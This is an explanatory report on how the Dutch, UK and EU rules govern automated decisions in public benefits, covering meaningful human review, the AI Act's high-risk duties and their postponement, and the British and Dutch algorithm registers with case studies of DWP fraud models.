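Predictive scores are harder to explain this way, because many small factors can combine to produce a single score. In April 2026 the Dutch authority published draft guidelines on this problem. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises them. Organisations would describe the system in general terms before the decision, then explain the individual result if the person asks. The authority suggests a short overview with further detail for those who want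 it. It also tells organisations to avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly".

An agency that investigates fraud may reasonably worry that a full explanation would teach people how to avoid detection. The draft allows it to withhold some details, but only for a specific reason, and the agency must tell the person that the explanation is incomplete.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

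The UK kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on February 5, 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, software can make most significant decisions by itself. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, request human intervention, and contest the result. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes this as a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

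Stricter limits remain for sensitive data. An agency that wants software to decide a disability pension claim from medical records needs the claimant's explicit consent or, more realistically, both a law that authorises the decision and a substantial public interest. The safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person.

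With the approval of both houses of Parliament, ministers can make regulations that specify what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could use this power to rule out a sham form of review as soon as one appears. They could also declare that a quick sign-off is meaningful, which would remove the safeguards from everyone whose claim an agency handles that way.

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets five conditions for human involvement to count. The reviewer should assess the decision while the assessment can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect.

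These conditions rule out several common arrangements. Spot checks don't count, because some people's cases go unchecked. If software decides 800 of 1,000 claims and passes the other 200 to caseworkers, the 800 are still solely automated. A supervisor who can reverse refusals only after they are sent is involved too late. People who design the system, or only enter data into it, don't count either. Under this draft, an Australian aged care assessor who interviews an older person at home and records the answers, but can't change the funding level, would provide no meaningful involvement.

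The draft is less protective when software applies fixed rules. The ICO considers that a system makes no decision of its own if it simply applies a rule that a human set. Its example is a shop's system that accepts some payment cards and rejects others. That is reasonable for payment cards, but an agency could make the same argument about South Africa's R624 income limit, even though applying that limit can take judgement.

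The Act is also looser for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision", even if nobody uses that opportunity. If a British intelligence agency ran a system like Israel's phone tracking, its decisions might not count as entirely automated as long as an officer could have stopped the messages, even if the officer never looked at them.

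The ICO's guidance is not yet final, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance as forthcoming on November 13. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) found that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### Review before or after the decision

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision, from human intervention, which someone can request afterwards. An agency in the EU must involve a person before it refuses a claim unless an exception applies, while a British agency can often wait until someone complains before involving one.

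Reviewing decisions only after people complain is much cheaper than checking every claim in advance. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims a week and wrongly refuses 80 people. Checking every claim for 20 minutes takes about nine full-time staff, as calculated earlier, and if they catch half the errors, 40 wrong refusals remain. One person might be able to handle all the complaints, but if only one in five of the wrongly refused people complains, 64 wrong refusals remain even if every complaint succeeds. Half of those people would have to complain for this approach to correct as many errors as advance review, and those who are ill or short of money are among the least likely to do so.

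A British agency could get much of the benefit of advance review at a lower cost by checking only the proposed refusals and letting the software approve the rest. If the software proposes refusing 250 of the 1,000 claims, reviewing them would take two or three staff. The Act allows this approach but doesn't require it.

### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The ICO's five conditions are similar to the Dutch authority's draft, but the Dutch draft goes further on what the reviewer should know. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that the authority published the final version in July 2025. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the EDPS, which supervises the EU's own institutions, is the most specific.

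| | ICO draft | Dutch authority's draft | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The data and factors behind the decision | Room to consider facts the algorithm didn't have, and to contact the person if necessary | A plain-language account of the logic, with confidence scores |
| Workload | No limit | One of the factors an organisation should plan for | A maximum for each shift, with breaks after demanding decisions |
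| Second reviewer | Not required | Not required | Yes, for decisions with legal effects or a high impact |
| Evidence that review works | A record of how the person was involved | Testing and monitoring | Override logs, error-detection rates and planted errors |

In its draft, the Dutch authority explains why a reviewer may need information beyond the algorithm's data. An algorithm might treat a very large sum as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when the person's address is confidential. A reviewer who is free to look beyond the algorithm's data can resolve either case quickly. The authority warns that if she is limited to that data, the decision may still count as solely automated. South Africa's appeal tribunal, which could consider only the records the agency already had, would probably fail this test.

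The EDPS's second reviewer could catch many more errors. If two people each catch half the errors, and the errors one misses are unrelated to those the other misses, together they catch 75 percent. They catch fewer if they miss errors for the same reason. For example, if neither can see the late payslip, the second reviewer adds cost without catching the error.

In the checklist, the EDPS also advises institutions against using a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. In the earlier calculation, review reduced total errors only if the system was wrong more than about 9 percent of the time, and a system that unreliable probably shouldn't be in use. If a system is good enough to use, an agency has more reason to focus its reviewers on the most harmful errors than to have them recheck everything.

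None of these three documents has the force of law, and the EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment. But only the checklist includes measures that would let an agency find out how many errors its reviewers miss.

### Classifying a benefits system under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current text. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the one that uses it the deployer, so an agency that builds and uses its own system is both.

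Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores each housing-support claim by how likely the claimant is to qualify. The agency first has to establish whether the software is AI. As in the American rules, a model that learned from past claims counts as AI, but fixed-rule software does not. The AI Act therefore would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, although the GDPR would have.

The agency then checks Annex III, a list of high-risk uses. The list includes AI that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This clearly covers the housing model. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a paper on allocating humanitarian aid, points out that a charity using a similar tool for its own clients is covered only if the charity acts on behalf of a public authority.

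It is safer to read Annex III as covering a model that selects claims for fraud investigation, because the purpose of the investigation is to decide whether to refuse or stop a payment. This is a harder case, though, because an agency could argue that the model chooses whom to check and doesn't assess eligibility.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk and doesn't materially influence the decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for departures from past decisions without replacing a person's assessment, or does preparatory work. Software that sorts scanned forms into folders would qualify. The housing model can't be exempt because it profiles people, which always makes a listed system high-risk.

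Summaries are the least clear case. A provider might argue that condensing forty pages of medical evidence is a preparatory task. But if the caseworker reads only the summary, the model can change the outcome of the claim by leaving out a letter. Canada's directive avoids this argument by covering summaries that officers use to assess eligibility.

The provider makes this judgement, and it has a commercial reason to prefer the exemption. It must document its reasons before the system goes on the market or into use, and national authorities can ask to see them, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). It must also register the system in an EU database, so outsiders will at least be able to see which providers have used the exemption. The European Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form, according to Cooley, another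 law firm.

### What the provider and the agency must do

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, though even training doesn't eliminate it.

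Article 14 does not require a person to decide each housing claim. An agency could comply by having a supervisor on the loop, who watches the results and can halt the system. But the GDPR restricts fully automated refusals, so the agency has to satisfy both laws. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, and it allows exceptions for police and border agencies.

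Under Article 26, the agency itself must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. American agencies have no such general duty. But the article doesn't specify how much time reviewers must have for each case, so an agency could give a well-trained caseworker 90 files a day and argue that it had complied.

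Article 27 requires the agency to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The agency must describe how and how often it will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment does not score the system or assign it a level.

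The provider registers the system in the EU database, and a public authority also registers its own use of it. The authority's entry includes a public summary of the rights assessment, but entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public. National registers, where they exist, can contain more or less information than the EU database.

Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or rights. The agency must explain what part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This fills a gap in the GDPR, whose strongest right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means. If a caseworker carefully reviewed the housing score and still refused the claim, the claimant could use Article 86 to find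 out how the score had influenced the caseworker's decision.

### Which public decisions Annex III covers

| Area | Covered | Left out or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Access to services | AI that assesses eligibility for essential benefits, or helps to grant, reduce or reclaim them | Fixed-rule software |
| Outbreak measures | AI that assesses the health risk posed by people entering the EU | AI that chooses whom to quarantine within a country |
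| Risk communication | None of the uses described earlier | Weather warnings, automatic translations and advice chatbots |
| Resource allocation | AI for emergency patient triage and for dispatching ambulances | Waiting lists for planned treatment; formulas that divide vaccines among regions |

Greece's Eva would probably be covered today, since it estimated the risk that arriving travellers carried a virus and selected some of them for testing. But its entry would go in the non-public part of the database because it is a border system. Travellers would learn more from an article like the one its designers published than from the official entry.

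An automated quarantine order for people already in the country would not be on the list, though it could confine someone for two weeks. Article 22 would still apply, because the order has a legal effect. The government would need either a law with suitable safeguards or a person who meaningfully reviewed each match. Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR would apply if a security service ran the system for national security purposes.

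The gap is widest in risk communication. Like Canada's directive, Annex III mostly covers decisions about particular people, so it doesn't apply to a mistranslated flood warning. Apart from the labelling rules described earlier, the AI Act requires very little of an agency that publishes automatic warnings.

It is unclear whether this would cover a formula like the UK's liver score. The formula ranks patients who already qualify for a transplant, so it may not assess eligibility, and most of them are not emergency patients. Medical software can also be high-risk because it needs independent approval as a medical device, but the duties for such software start later.

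### The new dates

The high-risk duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the regulation postponed the first three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections contain the classification rules and Articles 14, 26 and 27. The registration rules and Article 86 are elsewhere in the Act, but they depend on a system being classified as high-risk, so in practice they will probably be delayed too.

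| System | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system launched on or after December 2, 2027 | From launch |
| Annex III system launched earlier, with a significant design change on or after that date | From the change |
| Annex III system for public authorities launched earlier, with no such change | August 2, 2030 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

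The original Act already set August 2030 as an outer limit for older systems, though Cooley lists it as a new deadline for public authorities' systems in general. A benefits agency that launches a model in November 2027 has another 33 months to comply, unless it significantly changes the design, while one that launches the same model in January 2028 can't wait until 2030. This gives agencies and their suppliers a reason to hurry systems into use before the cutoff for older systems, which works against the purpose of an impact assessment.

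### Whether the delay was justified

The main argument for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, and a standard would specify what a provider should build and how to test it. Without one, a provider could spend heavily on a design that regulators later rejected, and an agency that had bought the system might have to replace it while processing claims.

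The Commission proposed that the duties for Annex III systems apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or on December 2, 2027 if that came first. The Parliament and the member states instead fixed the start at December 2, 2027. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it rules out an earlier start if the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same pressure in 2027.

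The case against the delay is strongest for duties that need no technical standard. An agency can add a sentence to its letters telling claimants that it uses AI, train its reviewers, and write down who might be harmed. During the 16-month postponement, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year will decide about 133,000 without having to do any of this under the AI Act.

Delaying some of an agency's duties under Articles 26 and 27 is reasonable because they depend on the provider meeting its own. A caseworker can't override a system that has no override function, and an agency can't fully assess the risks of a model that its supplier hasn't properly tested. But this doesn't justify delaying the duty to inform people, which lawmakers could have started in August 2026 while postponing the technical requirements.

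The GDPR still applies in the meantime, so an agency can't let software refuse claims by itself unless an exception allows it. The delay most hurts people whose claims a caseworker really reviewed. Article 22 doesn't protect them, and until the AI Act's duties begin, neither Article 22 nor the Act requires an agency to disclose that it used an AI score against them.

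## Public registers in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands

A claimant who is never told that software scored her claim may still be able to find the system in a public register. Canada publishes impact assessments and each US agency publishes its own inventory, but the United Kingdom and the Netherlands each keep one national register in which every agency answers the same questions. The two countries prioritize different systems in their registers.

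### What British departments must publish

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that a public body fills in for each algorithmic tool. The Government Digital Service, the government's central digital team, publishes the completed forms online. The government introduced the form in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central government in February 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies to government departments and to agencies that deal with the public. Local councils can choose whether to use it.

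A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public, or if it interacts with the public directly. Scoring or sorting cases counts as influence, even if a person makes the decision. Tools being piloted need records too. A chatbot like New York's would need a record because it interacts with the public directly, though it would probably fall outside Canada's directive. A model that forecasts flood risk for planning purposes would not need a record.

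According to the guidance in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the form has two parts. Tier 1 is a summary for the general public, with a couple of sentences on what the tool does and why. Tier 2, for journalists, charities and other specialists, names the official responsible and covers human review, training, appeals, data, performance and risks. Most teams need three to five hours to write a record once they have the information.

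The disclosure duty is the same whatever the stakes. A chatbot that suggests web pages needs the same form as a model that can delay someone's first benefit payment.

A department can leave out anything it could lawfully withhold if someone requested the complete record under the Freedom of Information Act, such as details that would help people game the tool. Under the policy, departments should give a vaguer answer rather than none. For example, a department worried about naming its databases could describe the kind of data they hold.

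The duty comes from government policy, not law. Departments seeking approval for some large digital projects must explain how they are meeting the standard, but *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) says that answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection.

The UK register was nearly empty until departments began complying with the mandate. It had 59 records in May 2025, of which 53 were less than a year old, according to Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). It had 125 by April 2026, and KBY Technologies' *UK Government AI Register* gives a total of 161 for that December. Of the 38 records first published in 2026, 22 were for tools that use large language models. These totals don't show how complete the register is, because they leave out tools that departments have not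 yet recorded.

### The Dutch register and the scandal behind it

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it ordered many to repay their full benefits because of small mistakes. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to help choose which applications to check, and the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Staff reviewed the applications it flagged but were not told why it had flagged them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

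The Dutch Algorithm Register opened in December 2022. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies publish in it, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2024.

Dutch agencies sort their systems into three categories. High-risk AI systems, as defined by the EU's AI Act, and "impactful" algorithms have priority for registration. Registering other systems is optional. Impactful algorithms have legal effects on people or change how the government treats them. They can be simple fixed rules, so Robodebt's averaging rule would have belonged in the register even though the AI Act would not have covered it.

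An entry describes the system's purpose and its effect on people, the role of staff, the legal basis, the data, how the software works, and how the agency manages the risks. It can also link to impact assessments.

### A British entry: advances on Universal Credit

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment, and those who can't manage until then can ask for a repayable advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely each request is to be fraudulent. The model's register entry, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, appeared in December 2025, more than four years after the model came into use.

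A claimant can learn from the entry that an employee decides every request the model flags, and that after a refusal she can appeal in the usual way or ask again. The entry doesn't show whether the model flagged her own request, and the employee who handled it can't tell her, because DWP doesn't tell staff which cases the model flagged.

DWP mixes the flagged requests with randomly chosen ones and gives employees no risk score, so they can't defer to one. Few of the systems described earlier protect so well against automation bias. But the register entry lists training as "N/A" and gives no caseload limit or estimate of how often staff make the wrong decision.

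The register entry gives no error rate, only that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk. That could mean that staff reject 60 percent of flagged requests and 20 percent of random ones, or 6 percent and 2 percent. Of every 100 people the model flags, 40 would have their requests approved in the first case and 94 in the second. Their payments arrive a median of one day later than payments approved automatically, which is a short delay for most people but not for someone with no money for food.

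Even a proper error rate would need careful interpretation, because DWP counts a flag as correct whenever an employee rejects the request, even if the request was honest and the employee was wrong to reject it.

DWP withheld 17 fields, including the model's name, its version number and the number of requests it handles. For each, it cited the part of the Freedom of Information Act that protects crime prevention, and it did not give the broader description that the policy prefers.

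### A Dutch entry: Smart Check

Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, the abandoned model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, explains human review better. It shows a claimant what each of the three employees handling her case would have done. Under Dutch administrative law, she could formally object to the final decision on her claim, but generally not to the decision to investigate it, which the model influenced.

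The entry is misleading about error rates because it omits the disappointing pilot. An auditor who relied on the entry would reach the wrong conclusion about whether the model worked. Journalists learned how the model had performed by investigating the project. A register could prevent such omissions by requiring agencies to add test results before marking a system as out of use.

### Whether disclosure helps fraudsters

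In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) refused to publish its bias tests of the advances model. It was concerned that publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* by the Public Law Project, a legal charity. The charity then obtained one of the tests through a freedom of information request. The test showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

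In July 2025, DWP itself published a newer test, a fairness assessment titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The assessment compares how often the model flagged each group with how often it flagged the largest group, and treats a ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 as notable. It then makes the same comparison for how often staff rejected the flagged requests.

The model flagged people under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and staff also rejected more of the younger group's requests. It also flagged older people more often, but those flags were less likely to be right. The model was more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, while staff rejected about the same share of flagged requests from each group. DWP concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it. Age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could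 test, because too few flagged people had answered its equality questions.

A fraudster could use this information, for example by making an invented claimant a 40-year-old British citizen. But he would still need an identity that passed DWP's other checks, and he would not know what else the model uses. The random checks would also sometimes catch him, however well he understood the model.

The savings at risk were small. DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is under £1.7 million a year, from advances worth about £800 million, and DWP would have lost it if fraudsters had learned to evade the model completely. The loss could have been larger if news of a weakness had attracted more fraud, though the department says its other controls prevented far more than the model did.

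There is no sign that disclosure caused such a surge. In October 2026 DWP put fraud across all benefits at 2.2 percent, the lowest since the pandemic. But that figure covers so much spending that a problem with advances would barely affect it.

### The test of a model for selecting reviews

The argument matters more for a newer AI model that DWP is testing to select Universal Credit claims for a Targeted Case Review, a check on whether someone is receiving the right amount. The department says staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 19, 2026). Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

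According to *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the reviews will reach millions of people in the coming years. The study includes interviews with 22 claimants who had been through one. Claimants may have to hand over months of bank statements, so being selected is a burden even for someone whose claim is correct.

Four weeks before the IBTimes UK article, a minister answered an MP's question about how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister said that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the rates (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The answer could be accurate, since a case review is not formally a fraud investigation and the advances model's output goes to an employee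 before any refusal. But an MP who read it would not have guessed that either model existed.

More money depends on the reviews than on the advances model, so DWP has a stronger reason to protect the new model's details. If the model flagged anyone who received more than three transfers of over £500 in a month, for example, and DWP published that rule, a fraudster would keep his transfers to £499. If DWP instead published that 30 percent of the selected claims turned out to be wrong, compared with 10 percent of randomly chosen ones, he would not learn what to change, but the public would learn that 70 percent of the people selected had correct claims.

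| Information | Use to a fraudster | What the department could do |
|---|---|---|
| Score thresholds and the exact signs of risk | High: shows what to change | Withhold, but let an independent auditor see them |
| Purpose and general types of data | Very low | Publish |
| Number of claims selected | Some: shows the odds of a check | Publish a yearly total or a range |
| Share of selections that were wrong | Very low | Publish, with the rate for random checks |
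| Bias tests | Low: hints at which groups the model flags | Publish the results for each group |
| Human review and appeal routes | None | Publish in full |

The ATRS guidance already supports most of this. It advises departments to limit technical detail where gaming is a risk, and says they may still be able to describe how a tool fits into the wider decision. Since the standard covers pilots, DWP should publish a record for the review model during the test, when the results could still affect whether the department adopts it.

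Departments can give outsiders confidential access to information they don't publish. MPs asked DWP to share its fairness results "in confidence if necessary", according to The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*. Confidential access lets someone outside the department check the thresholds, but the public has to trust that person's judgement.

### Whether registers change what agencies do

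Journalists use the British register. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) used a new entry in it to report that software was scanning claimants' messages, about two million a month, for signs that someone might be at risk. The top official at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had described such plans to MPs earlier that year, but the entry showed that the tool was already in use.

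Disclosure can also help the agency. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, suspected that a DWP fraud algorithm was unfairly targeting disabled people. After forcing the department to explain the algorithm, the group found that caseworkers received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases and appeared to decide them independently. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* concludes that, as far as the group can tell, the algorithm does not cause unfair targeting of disabled people. DWP could have avoided the dispute by publishing those facts at the start.

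There is much less evidence that registers make agencies improve their systems. DWP promised to retrain the advances model because of its own bias test, five months before the register entry appeared. By then the department had faced years of pressure from campaigners and MPs. In May 2025 the Government Digital Service was still planning to assess whether the records were achieving their purpose.

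Departments have needed outside pressure to publish at all. Elena Hess-Rheingans, who was responsible for helping departments adopt the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting "doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their ATRS records". DWP refused a January 2025 request for a list of the tools it planned to register, saying that it would publish the information eventually and wanted to choose when.

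The ICO, which also enforces freedom of information law, overruled DWP that September. In its *Decision notice* (2025), the ICO said that some of the tools were already in use or close to being put out to tender, and that an indefinite delay was unfair to the public. It gave DWP 30 days to release the list or face possible contempt proceedings.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project points out that nobody can formally appeal against a blank field in a register record, so departments risk "marking their own homework" (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Someone who wants to know how many requests the advances model flags can make a freedom of information request and complain to the ICO if DWP refuses. That process took almost eight months for the list of tools. The government could shorten it by letting people challenge a blank field directly, with the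 ICO deciding whether the department had a good reason to withhold the information.
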